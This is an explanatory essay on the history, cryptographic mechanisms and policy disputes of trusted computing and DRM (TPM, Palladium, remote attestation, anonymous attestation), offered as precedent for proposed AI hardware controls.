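# Trusted Computing and DRM Disputes as Precedents for Hardware That Refuses Unapproved Instructions

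## What the trusted computing and DRM disputes were about

Trusted computing uses hardware and software to record which programs a computer runs and to prove to someone else that the record is accurate. Digital rights management (DRM) technology limits what buyers can do with their copies of films, songs, games or programs. In the late 1990s, the largest computer companies began planning trusted computing for personal computers, partly so that film studios and record labels would be willing to sell to PC owners. Engineers, civil-liberties groups, lawyers and customers argued about the plan for years.

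Trusted computing and DRM both treat a machine's owner as a possible attacker. Ordinary security tools, such as passwords, virus scanners and firewalls, protect the owner from everyone else, and the owner can switch them off. Security engineers call the attackers and attacks that a design should withstand its threat model. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, Seth Schoen complained that the new designs deliberately supported threat models that count the owner as a threat. He wrote that such models were the exception in the history of computer security, and that the companies left them out when they explained their plans to the public.

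Machines of this kind have respectable uses. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University and one of the loudest critics of trusted computing, passed on an example from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. A car's owner should not be able to wind back the odometer before selling the car. The odometer serves the next buyer, so it has to resist tampering by an owner who has regular access to it. On this view, DRM on a PC also requires the designer to "treat the user as the enemy".

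The argument was hard to settle because one mechanism can serve both purposes. A chip can keep track of the exact version of a program on a computer. If a virus alters the program, the owner would want to know, and would want the bank to know. But if the owner alters it on purpose, the chip records the change in the same way, and other people's computers may then refuse to deal with the altered machine. Microsoft's engineers and outside observers could therefore describe the same design very differently. *An Overview of Palladium*, Brian LaMacchia's slide talk on Microsoft's version of trusted computing, gives the goal as "protect software from software" and illustrates it with a virus that posts the user's tax records to a newsgroup. *"Palladium" Plan for Trustworthy OS Revealed* (2002), an analyst report from Directions on Microsoft, describes the system as a vault whose contents even the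 user or administrator could not change without permission from the party that secured them.

The word "trusted" adds to the confusion. Anderson traced it to the US Department of Defense, which defines a trusted component as one that can break the security policy. People rely on such a component whether or not it deserves their confidence. A film studio trusts a trusted computer in this sense, but the computer's owner may have no reason to.

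### A film that only an approved player may open

Most of these systems use the same few pieces of cryptography. For example, a studio might want to sell a film over the internet to people who will watch it in an approved player, a program that shows the film and offers no way to copy it.

The studio first encrypts the file with a key, a long secret number without which the file is unreadable. To sell the film, the studio has to supply the key. In ordinary encrypted mail, the sender and recipient both want to keep the key from eavesdroppers. The studio's customer is both the recipient and a suspected eavesdropper, so the key has to reach the customer's computer but stay hidden from the customer.

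The studio therefore wants to release the key only to the approved player, and it needs a way to recognise that program. It can use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's code that changes if anyone changes the code. As Schoen explained, a hash distinguishes one program from another without showing whether either is good or bad. Somebody still has to decide which fingerprints go on the approved list.

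A customer could run a doctored player and send the studio the hash of the approved one. Digital signatures make this harder. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a chip in the computer measures the player and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip, the customer cannot easily forge the report. The customer could still invent a pair of keys and claim that they belong to a chip, so the chip's manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip.

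Anderson explained the process using Disney's *Snow White* as an example. The customer's machine proves to Disney's server that it is running an authorised player, shielded from film-copying tools. This proof is called remote attestation. The server then sends the encrypted film and a key that only the chip can unseal. The chip gives the player the key as long as the machine complies with a policy controlled by the player's maker. Disney could sell only to players whose makers agreed to its conditions, which could restrict the customer's hardware or region, or charge a dollar for every viewing.

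Nothing in this arrangement stops the owner from running other software, and the two sides agreed on this more than the dispute suggests. In *dangers of TCPA/palladium*, a reply to critics on a cryptography mailing list, Peter Biddle (2002) wrote that he believed Microsoft's design, which he had worked on since 1997, would not prevent people from doing anything they could do with their PCs. Schoen, on the other side, called the opposite belief the most common misconception about trusted computing. The pressure on the owner is indirect. Anderson wrote that an owner can turn the system off, but the chip will then withhold the keys to protected files. If enough of the owner's files and services depend on those keys, the freedom to turn it off is not worth much. Game consoles, by contrast, refuse to run unapproved programs at all. Arguments about "enforcement hardware" (a device built to refuse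 actions that break a rule, even when its owner wants them) often confuse the two approaches. The devices that some AI safety researchers now propose mostly resemble the console.

### Who wanted what

The film and music companies feared copying. By 2002 people were exchanging films and songs over the internet for free, and a digital copy loses no quality. Microsoft's project began with that fear, according to *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002), the Newsweek article that revealed the project to the public. Biddle was Microsoft's liaison with the makers of DVD drives in 1997 when he started to think about Hollywood's worries. He joined two Microsoft researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli, and the three worked on virtual vaults inside Windows alongside their regular jobs. They soon concluded that protecting a film from its buyer and protecting a person's data from an intruder were linked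 problems, and that at least part of any solution had to be built into chips.

Anderson gives the fullest account of the computer companies' motives, but he opposed trusted computing and was inferring them. He argued that Intel already had most of the market for PC processors and could grow only if the market grew, so it wanted the PC to be the hub of the home network. That required DRM, because entertainment would sell home computers and studios would release it only to machines with DRM. Without it, people would use some other device for entertainment at home. In his account, Microsoft shared this interest in entertainment. It could also reduce unlicensed copying by tying each copy of Windows and Office to one machine, and make customers' documents harder to move to a rival's software. Anderson thought this last advantage was the most valuable. A remark Bill Gates made to Levy gives him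 some support. Gates said that Microsoft had begun with music and then realised that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains". He meant this as a benefit to users, who would be able to send messages that nobody could forward.

Large employers also had an interest in trusted computing. Levy expected banks, health care firms and government offices to adopt Palladium first, then big corporations, and consumers last. A company that stops its staff from sending documents outside the firm is restricting the use of computers it owns, which is much less controversial than a studio restricting a computer in somebody's house.

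Home computer owners had always been able to install any program, write their own, or replace the operating system without asking anyone, and they expected to run what they liked. Schoen thought they would rightly reject a computer that treated all software as bad until some authority had signed it. They also did not want to be identified. The privacy group EPIC obtained US government documents on Microsoft's plan, and EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium* draws attention to the "unique machine identifiers" described there, which might let outsiders track what a user did. LaMacchia concedes in his slides that the chip's keys are essentially equivalent to such identifiers and proposes temporary substitute identities as a remedy.

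### From the alliance to mass use

Intel had already met this objection. By Anderson's account, it started a programme in the mid-1990s to build security functions into the main processor, and the serial number in the Pentium III was a first step. The public reacted badly, and Intel looked for partners. On 11 October 1999 it joined Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft in founding an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (1999), or TCPA. In their announcement, which is about online commerce, the founders promised a specification that would let a computer's owner "maintain complete control over information contained by the system". The announcement does not mention films or music.

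Even so, the alliance met with suspicion early. In April 2000 The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000) reported that the alliance had about 70 members, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about the plans. By January 2001 the alliance had a version 1.0 specification, and IBM had begun adding encryption chips to its NetVista desktop computers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). IBM ThinkPad laptops with a TCPA-type chip were on sale from May 2002. This type of chip was the ancestor of today's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and a record of the software a computer started.

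Levy's June 2002 article made the name Palladium public. Microsoft had formally approved the project the previous October and hoped to ship it in a version of Windows due around 2004, with special chips from Intel and AMD. Palladium and the alliance's chip were still separate. Biddle wrote that August that the existing TPM lacked functions Palladium needed, and that Microsoft was working within the alliance to bring the two together.

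In January 2003 Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, or NGSCB. It told reporters that the new name described the effort better and that another firm had rights to the old one, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft drops 'Palladium' code name*. According to *Microsoft De-Names Palladium*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the more likely reason was that "Palladium" had picked up too many bad associations, many of them undeserved. On 8 April the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an incorporated body with a board and annual dues of 7,500 to 50,000 dollars, replaced the alliance. Most of the alliance's 200 members learned of its end from a mass e-mail sent that morning, according to Dennis Fisher's *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (2003).

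In May 2004 a Microsoft product manager, Mario Juarez, told Ryan Naraine (2004), in *Microsoft: Full Steam Ahead for Palladium*, that reports of the plan's death were false. A year later, Microsoft had reduced what it would ship in the next version of Windows to a feature that encrypts the disk and checks the startup files, and that could use a TPM to do so. The TPM, however, became widespread. Some twenty years after the founding of the alliance, the Trusted Computing Group claimed that manufacturers had put its technologies into more than a billion devices, and Microsoft went on to require a TPM for Windows 11. The group's figure counts devices that contain the technology and does not show how many owners or others relied on it.

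### The proposals for AI, and two questions

The history matters now because some AI safety researchers want similar hardware in far more dangerous settings than the home. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, imagine a terrorist group that uses advanced AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. In their scheme, data-centre processors would not run an AI program without a certificate of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. They call the secure hardware that does the checking a "provable contract". More modest proposals concern only AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers chips that report their own location, to support export controls, and licensing regimes under which chips would need permission to run. The Center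 for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, points out that such mechanisms are already in ordinary use, including the TPM and the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications.

One question about any device of this kind is whether people will accept it. Levy asked his readers whether they would buy Palladium, and Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, told him that the company would have to ship 100 million copies before it made a difference. Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to make it refuse uncertified code, so adoption would depend on legislators rather than buyers. Companies and governments would have to agree to the rule and to whoever writes the approved list.

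The second question is whether the device will hold up against people who do not accept it. A law can require a laboratory to install a lock, but the laboratory may still employ someone who wants to get past it. Levy wondered whether a well-publicised crack might destroy confidence in Palladium early on, and England told him that the first version would certainly ship with bugs. Biddle admitted that hardware could always give the system false information, since the design only moved the problem into hardware, and he thought extensive protection against physical tampering was a waste of time for most computers. Anderson expected that anyone with tools and patience could break the early versions, for instance by reading the signals between the processor and the security chip. He thought this would become much harder and more expensive once manufacturers moved the chip's functions into the processor,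 though a serious and well-funded opponent would still manage it.

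## How trusted computing measures a machine and reports on it

Microsoft wanted four additions to PC hardware: memory curtaining, secure input and output, sealed storage and remote attestation. Schoen objected to the plan as a whole, but he thought each addition could stop real attacks if programmers used it.

Memory curtaining stops programs from reading or changing one another's memory. On an ordinary PC in 2003, an intruder who gained control of the operating system could often read whatever a program had in memory. Curtained memory would be closed even to the operating system. Programmers could have achieved much the same isolation by rewriting operating systems and device drivers, but with hardware support people could keep most of their existing software. Intel and AMD were both developing processors for the purpose. Microsoft planned to run a small second kernel on them, called the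 Nexus, to manage the protected programs. (A kernel is the core of an operating system.)

Secure input and output is a protected path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen. It would block the keyloggers that intruders used to record what someone typed and the screen-grabbers they used to copy what the screen showed. It would also let a program determine whether its input came from a person at the machine or from other software. A customer could not use a second program to record a studio's film from the screen.

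Sealed storage encrypts data so that only a given machine in a given software state can decrypt it. PCs usually kept their keys on the same disk as the files the keys protected, so an intruder who could reach the files could also reach the keys. Schoen's example is a private diary. The e-mail worm SirCam had been sending files from infected computers to randomly chosen strangers. If it sent out a sealed diary, the recipients could not read it, and if an intruder altered the diary program, the altered version could not open the diary either.

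Schoen thought remote attestation, a signed report on what a machine is running, was the most revolutionary of the four features and the one DRM depended on.

Sealed storage and remote attestation can rely on the TPM, but memory curtaining and secure input and output need changes to the processor and other parts of the PC.

### Recording what a computer starts

Software cannot reliably check itself, because a virus that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable it (Osborn and Challener, 2013, *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*). The record of what a computer has run therefore has to be kept where software cannot rewrite it. The industry group wanted a part that added no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so it chose a small chip that does nothing until software sends it a command.

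A PC starts in stages. The BIOS, the firmware built into the machine, runs before anything else. It starts the boot loader, a short program on the disk, and the boot loader starts the kernel. With a TPM, each stage computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the chip before handing over control. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The chip adds it to a register, a small storage slot, by this rule:

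new value = H(old value followed by the measurement)

H is the hash function. Software can only send the register another measurement, not write a value to it directly. The registers return to their starting values when the machine restarts.

A toy version shows the effect. Suppose each program is a four-digit number and the hash of any number is its remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. To record a program, the chip writes the program's hash after the register's current value, hashes the resulting four-digit number, and stores the result in the register. The BIOS is 2019, which hashes to 79, so the chip hashes 0079 and gets 79. The boot loader is 7350, which hashes to 75, so the chip hashes 7975 and gets 21. The kernel's hash is 47, so the chip hashes 2147 and gets a final value of 13. The table's right-hand columns repeat the calculation with one digit of the boot loader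 changed.

| Program | Original code | Measurement | Register | Code after the change | Measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 2019 | 79 | 79 | 2019 | 79 | 79 |
| Boot loader | 7350 | 75 | 21 | 7450 | 78 | 24 |
| Kernel | 8874 | 47 | 13 | 8874 | 47 | 22 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value is 22 instead of 13, because each value depends on the ones before it. Starting the same programs in a different order would also change the final value.

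The altered boot loader cannot erase its own measurement, which the BIOS recorded before the boot loader ran. But it measures the kernel, and it could send a false number to hide the alteration. This works in the toy version, where sending 38 instead of 47 makes the chip hash 2438 and returns the register to 13. The early TPMs used SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit output, so an attacker who wanted a particular final value would have to try about 10^48 numbers.

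SHA-1 has since weakened in a different respect. Osborn and Challener estimated that by 2013 finding two inputs with the same hash took about 2^61.5 attempts, against the 2^80 its designers had intended. This would help someone who writes two programs with the same hash, one harmless and one not, and gets the harmless one approved, but it would not help someone trying to match the hash of another person's program. The current version of the standard, TPM 2.0, lets manufacturers replace the hash function.

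Nothing measures the code that runs first, so everyone who relies on the register also relies on that code. Osborn and Challener say that manufacturers should write-protect the code completely, since an attacker who could change it could feed the chip a perfect set of false measurements.

### Sealing a key to a state

Software can ask the chip to encrypt a key together with the register values required to release it. Only that chip can decrypt the result. When software asks for the key, the chip decrypts the package, compares the values inside with its current registers and releases the key only if they match. Microsoft's disk encryption program, BitLocker, protects its key this way. In the toy PC, the chip releases a disk key encrypted together with the value 13 after a normal start. After a start with the altered boot loader, the register holds 22, so the chip does not release the key and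 the disk stays unreadable. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it either, because that computer's chip cannot decrypt the package.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) lets the sender of a protected message choose the measurement values required to open it. An owner can seal a diary to their own software, and a studio can seal a film key to the software it prefers. The chip's role ends once it releases the key. The group noted that data decrypted outside the chip can go to any system, so any further restriction depends on the approved program.

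### Reporting to a remote server

A bank's server, for example, might check the state of a customer's PC before accepting a payment. The server sends the PC a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip hashes its register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key reserved for such reports. Software on the PC sends the signed report to the server, along with certificates for the chip and a log of the individual measurements.

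The server checks the signature and the certificates, then reruns the register calculation from the log. If someone has removed or altered a log entry, the result will not match the signed value, so the log can be stored on an ordinary disk. The server then compares the entries with its list of approved programs and decides whether to continue. The nonce stops an owner from saving a report made while the PC was in an approved state and sending it after changing the software.

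### The chip blocks no program

The PC with the altered boot loader still starts, and the chip keeps adding measurements to its registers. The Trusted Computing Group stated the principle that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not misreport the states it has been in. Access is refused only when a key is withheld or the bank's server rejects the machine.

The firmware feature that Microsoft calls Secure Boot instead checks a digital signature on the boot loader before running it, so it can stop the machine from starting. A PC may have both Secure Boot and a TPM, which makes them easy to confuse.

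Many people on both sides of the dispute lost sight of the fact that the chip only measured and reported, and that any refusal would come from whoever received the report. Some critics expected the new PCs to refuse unapproved software. By Schoen's account, some of the developers defended attestation on the ground that an owner could always decline to give a report, which ignores what happens when a bank insists on one. Anderson, who was as hostile as anyone, described the mechanism correctly. He wrote that the chip in the initial design supervised the start-up so that the PC ended in a predictable state, while in the 2003 design it was a "passive monitoring component". People who had read about the earlier design therefore had some reason to be confused.

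A DNA synthesiser with a TPM and no other safeguard would therefore still make any sequence its owner typed in.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, and the manufacturer's certificate for that key shows that a report comes from a real chip. If the chip signed every report with this key, any two websites could compare records and see that they had dealt with the same computer. Putting one shared key into every chip would hide the individual machine, but *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) points out that as soon as somebody extracted the key from one chip and published it, nobody could tell real chips from fake ones. A workable scheme has to keep uncompromised chips anonymous while still exposing compromised ones.

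The group's original answer was a trusted intermediary called a privacy certification authority. The chip creates a new signing key, called an attestation identity key, and sends the public half to the authority, using its endorsement key to show that it is genuine. The authority checks the endorsement key against its list of valid chips and, if it finds a match, issues a certificate for the new key, encrypted so that only that chip can decrypt it. Websites receive the new key and its certificate but not the endorsement key. The authority can remove a compromised chip from the list, or treat a chip as suspect if it requests very many certificates.

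Camenisch listed several drawbacks. An owner who wants a new identity for every transaction needs the authority each time, so it must always be online, yet it must be as secure as certification authorities that normally work offline. If the authority shares its records with a website or leaks them, the website can identify the chip. It was also unclear who would run such a service.

In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which removes the certificate authority from the transaction. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. The chip chooses a secret number, f, and an issuer certifies it without learning it. The chip can later prove to a website that it holds a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate. To let websites spot compromised chips, it also sends a pseudonym, N, computed by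 raising a base number to the power f.

Small numbers show how this can work. Let f be 7, let the website's base be 2, and keep only the remainder after division by 23. Then 2^7 is 128, which leaves 13, so N is 13. The chip now has to prove that it holds the exponent behind 13:

- The chip picks a random number, say 9, and sends the remainder of 2^9, which is 6.
- The website replies with a random challenge, say 3.
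- The chip computes 9 − 3 × 7 = −12. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps under this rule, so it can add 22 and send 10.
- The website computes 2^10 × 13^3 and takes the remainder. It gets 6, which matches the number the chip sent at the start.

The check works because the sevens cancel out. Someone who doesn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one guessed challenge but not to all of them. The random 9 hides the 7 from the website. The full protocol uses the same technique to prove that the issuer certified the same exponent. With numbers of realistic size, no one knows a practical way to work back from the result (here 13) to the secret exponent (here 7).

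A second website with a base of 3 would see a different pseudonym, because 3^7 leaves 2, and the two sites could not link 13 with 2. If someone extracts the secret from a chip and publishes it, each website can compute the matching pseudonym and reject it. A website that always uses the same base can also recognise a chip on each visit and count how often it returns. If the chip picks a random base every time, the website can neither link nor count its visits. DAA hides only the chip, and Camenisch noted that compromised software on the PC could identify the machine by adding a label to every message.

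### What a hash leaves out

A hash identifies a program but does not show that it is secure, so an approved kernel's hash stays the same after researchers discover a serious flaw in it. The hash also describes the program only as it was when it loaded. Chen and Morris (2003), in *Certifying Program Execution with Secure Processors*, observed that under the alliance's design, someone who tampered with the memory chips or their connections could alter a running program without being detected.

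People also disagree about what belongs on the list, and change their minds. IBM met this problem with the earlier 4758, a small armoured computer on a card that could prove to outsiders which software it was running. According to *Outbound Authentication for Programmable Secure Coprocessors* (Smith, 2002), different customers trusted different programs, and software developers wanted to be able to decide later that some versions of their own code were untrustworthy.

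Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. The Trusted Computing Group expected manufacturers to publish signed reference values for their products, and acknowledged that every bug fix or upgrade would invalidate the old ones. It left vendors to handle this.

Suppose that people with one model of computer use 5 versions of the BIOS, 3 of the boot loader, 10 of the kernel, 8 of the graphics driver, 6 of the network driver, 4 of the disk driver and 5 of the sound driver. The number of combinations is 5 × 3 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 144,000, and each gives a different final register value. If the four drivers can load in any of their 24 possible orders, there are about 3.5 million values. Even with a fixed order, one new version of the kernel adds 14,400 combinations.

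With the measurement log, a remote server can look up each program separately, so it needs 41 entries instead of 144,000, and a new kernel adds only one. But every new version of every component still needs someone's approval, and a small company's driver or a kernel that an owner compiled at home may never get it.

The log does not help with sealed keys, because the chip compares only register values. A legitimate update to the boot loader therefore makes the key unavailable, as a virus would, unless software first reseals the key to the new value. TPM 2.0 eased this problem by allowing a key to be unsealed in any of several states, or with a digital signature from an administrator's smartcard.

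Some researchers concluded that attestation should describe what software does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, called existing methods "static, inexpressive" and poorly suited to networks of varied machines. They proposed using a virtual machine, a layer of software that runs other programs and can observe them, to report on a program's behaviour. Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, wanted machines to attest to security properties instead of exact configurations. An owner could then switch to a different program with the same properties without losing access. A remote server would still need a reason to believe the claim. It could trust whoever certified the property, or it could check the claim itself, as with the proofs that some AI safety researchers now want.

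## The arguments over Palladium: who should control a computer

Three years before Palladium became public, Intel tried to give every PC an identity that other computers could read. Early in 1999 it announced that each Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number, fixed in the factory. In its FAQ, quoted in Shimpi's *Intel Pentium III* (1999), Intel called the number an identifier for the processor and "by association, its system". According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, Intel wanted to establish each machine's identity that year and add more security functions in 2000.

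Privacy groups objected that the number would follow people around the internet. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* compared it to a Social Security number and reported a call for a boycott, with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Intel partly gave way by changing its control program so that the number was off by default, according to a company briefing sheet that The Register (2000) printed. EPIC and another privacy group, Junkbusters, still went ahead with the boycott. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that they feared software makers and online shops could force customers to turn the number back on.

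The EU's data protection authorities, who met as the Article 29 Working Party, discussed trusted computing in their *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004). They wrote that researchers had learned from Intel's setback and turned to cryptography that protects privacy, and they welcomed Direct Anonymous Attestation as an improvement.

Anonymity did not settle the dispute over Palladium, though, because a bank that doesn't know whose computer it is dealing with can still reject the computer for running software the bank doesn't approve of. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, called anonymous attestation a second-best solution for the general public and thought it would be better if nobody demanded attestations from the public.

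### Anderson on power over other people's files

Anderson published the first version of his FAQ within days of the Palladium announcement. His main argument was that trusted computing gives the maker of a program power over the files it creates. The maker decides what may be done with them, keeps the rules on a server and can change them later. Other people's computers apply those rules whether or not their owners agree, so whoever runs the server, or can give orders to the company that runs it, has power over files on computers everywhere. Anderson compared this to making everyone use the same bank, accountant or lawyer.

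Anderson thought software companies would use this power against their competitors. A law firm that wanted to switch from Microsoft Office to a rival program in 2003 had to install the program, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent the firm protected documents, it would also need a signed certificate from each client before it could move those documents. Anderson cited a theory that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. If a hundred customers would each have to spend 5,000 dollars to switch, the company is worth about half a million dollars, and doubling the cost of switching would double its value.

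European law let companies take a rival's product apart to make a compatible one, but Anderson noted that this was only a right to try. A patient programmer can work out an undocumented file format, but can't read an encrypted file without the key. Printer makers had put chips in ink cartridges since 1996 so that their printers could reject refills. Most software companies couldn't afford to develop hardware to lock out rivals in a similar way, but trusted computing would provide it.

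Anderson also worried about censorship. A program that regularly downloads a list of pirated songs to delete can also download a list of banned documents. He expected this to happen gradually, starting with the police getting a court order against a pornographic picture of a child or a manual on sabotaging railway signals. Then somebody would get an order in a libel or copyright case. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written, including her children's birthday cards. His scenario depends on programmers including a deletion feature and on courts ordering its use. Schoen said this kind of remote control was not part of Microsoft's design, but he agreed that if programmers included it, trusted computing would make it essentially impossible for the user to override.

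### Safford's and Needham's replies

David Safford of IBM Research replied to Anderson and two other critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002). He said that he was speaking for himself, not for IBM, and that he was defending only the alliance's chip, while Palladium and DRM would "have to defend themselves".

Many of Safford's points were corrections. Anderson had written in his first version that the chip checked hardware against an approved list and software against a list of revoked serial numbers, and that owners couldn't make it ignore pirated software even by turning it off. Safford replied that the specification contained no such lists and that the chip could not control what a computer ran. In his August 2003 version, Anderson assigned the checks to Microsoft's Nexus kernel instead and dropped the claim about pirated software.

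Safford also argued that a tool isn't bad just because someone can use it for DRM. He thought DRM was "stupid" and that it took away consumers' existing rights. But he compared the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists could use it. Trusted computing could make any application, good or bad, more secure, and he valued the protection it gave his own keys and files.

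This is a good reply to anyone who condemns the chip merely because DRM could use it, but it doesn't answer Anderson's argument about who would set the rules once many programs depended on the chip. In Safford's examples of good uses, which protect an owner's keys and files from viruses, the owner sets the rules and the chip doesn't have to prove anything to outsiders. He wrote that most applications didn't need such proof, and that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked it to. The IBM chips on sale in 2002 therefore had little to do with the remote attestation that critics feared.

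Needham's example of the odometer supports making devices that work against their owners, because an odometer protects a car's next buyer. Anderson accepted that some applications need to constrain the user, but he thought that on a PC the constraint would mostly help companies extract more money from customers.

The comparison is also weaker because an odometer restricts less than remote attestation does. An odometer protects one number, under a rule that is the same for every car. With remote attestation, the other party learns about all the software the computer has measured and can set its own rules about it. In his 2004 comments, Schoen made a different comparison with cars, arguing that nobody would say car enthusiasts had full control of a car they could start and drive anywhere but could not modify.

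### Schoen on compelling a choice of software

On an ordinary PC, nobody at the other end of a connection can be sure what software the owner is using, so websites and companies can't reliably punish people for their choice of software. Schoen argues that remote attestation would remove this uncertainty, letting anyone who offers a service people need decide which software they use.

Some online banks in 2003 claimed to require Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Customers with another browser could set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the bank never noticed. When Microsoft's MSN website briefly refused to serve pages to other companies' browsers, users got around the block in the same way. If MSN had demanded an attestation, the chip would have reported the real browser and the trick would have failed. A site could also demand an attestation for reasons unrelated to security,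 such as making sure that visitors used a program that forced them to see advertisements.

Schoen's other main example is Samba, a free program that lets computers without Windows share files with Windows computers. Its developers studied how Windows file servers communicated and wrote their own version, without needing Microsoft's help. If Windows computers demanded attestations from file servers, Microsoft could lock Samba out permanently.

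In 2004 Schoen added that this could happen even if nobody intended it. He thought that checking whether an unfamiliar program was safe enough to approve could cost millions of dollars in some cases. Without attestation, people who want an unusual program to work with a popular one can do the work themselves, as Samba's developers did, but attestation would make their work useless until the company behind the popular program paid to check it. The company would have little reason to do so. Developers would check the most common systems first, so less common systems would work with fewer services and become even less popular.

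Schoen gave the example of Netrek, an old online game whose source code anyone could read and change. To prevent cheating, its servers accepted only approved copies of the program. The developers wanted other people to write compatible programs, but anyone who did so still needed approval before playing on those servers. Netrek checked for approved copies entirely in software, and not very securely, but Schoen thought the same conflict would arise with a TPM.

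Schoen objected much less to memory curtaining, secure input and output, and sealed storage. All three could help DRM, but he called attestation the "linchpin". He did worry that sealed storage could make lock-in worse, because a program could seal its files so that no rival program could read them.

### Stallman on free software

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement to promote software that users may study, change and share, called the plan "treacherous computing". Stallman (2002), in *Can you trust your computer?*, asked whom a computer should take its orders from. He argued that people who use proprietary software can't see or change what it does, so they can't remove features that work against them. They can switch to free software, where other programmers will take out any malicious feature. Trusted computing threatened this option, because computers or companies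 might accept only authorised programs, and an altered program would no longer be authorised.

Anderson made a similar argument about the General Public License (GPL), under which many programmers publish free software. The licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. Anderson feared that a modified version would need an expensive security evaluation and a certificate before it could work with other trusted programs. People would still have the legal right to change the code, but that right would be less useful, and volunteers might stop contributing. Safford called this "pure invention". The alliance did not certify code, and IBM was preparing to release software for using the chip with Linux, the free operating system, under the GPL.

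As Schoen pointed out, the new PCs would still run unapproved programs. The security model gave no reason to ban them, because it relied on stopping programs from interfering with each other. Stallman had warned that people might not be able to run free operating systems at all, although he attributed this only to "some versions" of the plan. A narrower version of his objection remains, which is that a bank or film studio might refuse to deal with a home-made version of Linux even though it would run.

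Stallman was less interested in the details than Schoen was because he rejected the goal. Supporters' claims about the benefits of trusted computing were, he wrote, "often correct, just not important". He compared it to GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program that gives the recipient of an encrypted document an ordinary copy to keep, forward or print. With trusted computing, the sender could let the recipient read the document on the screen but not keep a copy. Stallman imagined a boss who e-mails an employee a risky order that disappears before anything goes wrong, leaving the employee unable to prove who gave it.

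The IWGDPT (2006), an international working group of data protection commissioners, later warned that people might lose their right to see information a government agency held about them if the rights to open the document containing it had expired.

### Whether anyone has to use it

The industry generally answered that nobody had to use trusted computing. In a briefing, the Trusted Computing Group (2004) said it was committed to preserving consumers' freedom to choose their hardware and software.

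Anderson replied that turning the chip off would become harder as other people adopted the system. He pointed out that many people used Microsoft Word only because their friends and colleagues sent them Word documents. He thought turning the chip off might be "simply intolerable" by 2008, though Stallman later wrote that even in 2015 nobody was using TPMs for DRM.

The Article 29 Working Party sided with the critics on whether using the chip was voluntary. The specification gave control of the chip to the computer's owner, and at work the owner is the employer. The regulators concluded that companies could not claim that individuals had a "free and full choice". People could still choose at home, but the regulators expected the chip to become a de facto standard, necessary for taking part in the information society. Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar, quoted this passage in *Article 29 Working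 Party Report* (2004), a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and called the industry's claim the "opt-in myth".

In the same year, the Trusted Computing Group drafted principles for companies that used its technology. The group condemned coercing people into using the chip, but allowed it where it was "completely appropriate". Its example was a bank, which it said might not stay solvent for long without remote attestation. Schoen replied that no bank was demanding attestations at the time, and that customers were often eager to adopt security measures voluntarily. He feared that each company would call coercion a business necessity because its competitors were doing it. The group had no means of enforcing the principles. Stanford CIS (2005) praised the published version as balanced, but predicted that some of its solutions would not prevent the problems.

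Schoen accepted that customers might punish some abuses by going elsewhere, but he doubted that this would work for books, films and news, because copyright usually leaves only one supplier for each work. Someone who dislikes the conditions for a particular film can't buy that film from a competitor.

Governments also have reason to worry about computers that depend on somebody else's approval. At a 2003 symposium in Berlin, Anderson imagined a future American president with one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all of China's PCs. After hearings that year, the German interior and economics ministries published comments on the plans of the Trusted Computing Group and Microsoft, according to Stanford CIS (2004).

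By August 2012 the German government had published key points on trusted computing. In the English text, the German Federal Government (2013) said that, for reasons of public and national security, nobody outside the public administration's sphere of influence should have even partial control over the administration's trusted computing systems. It also called on manufacturers to offer devices that gave private users "complete control" at all times. When the Trusted Computing Group submitted TPM 2.0 as an international standard, the German standards body DIN objected that TPM 2.0 did not meet the government's requirements, especially those on control, and asked for the submission to be withdrawn.

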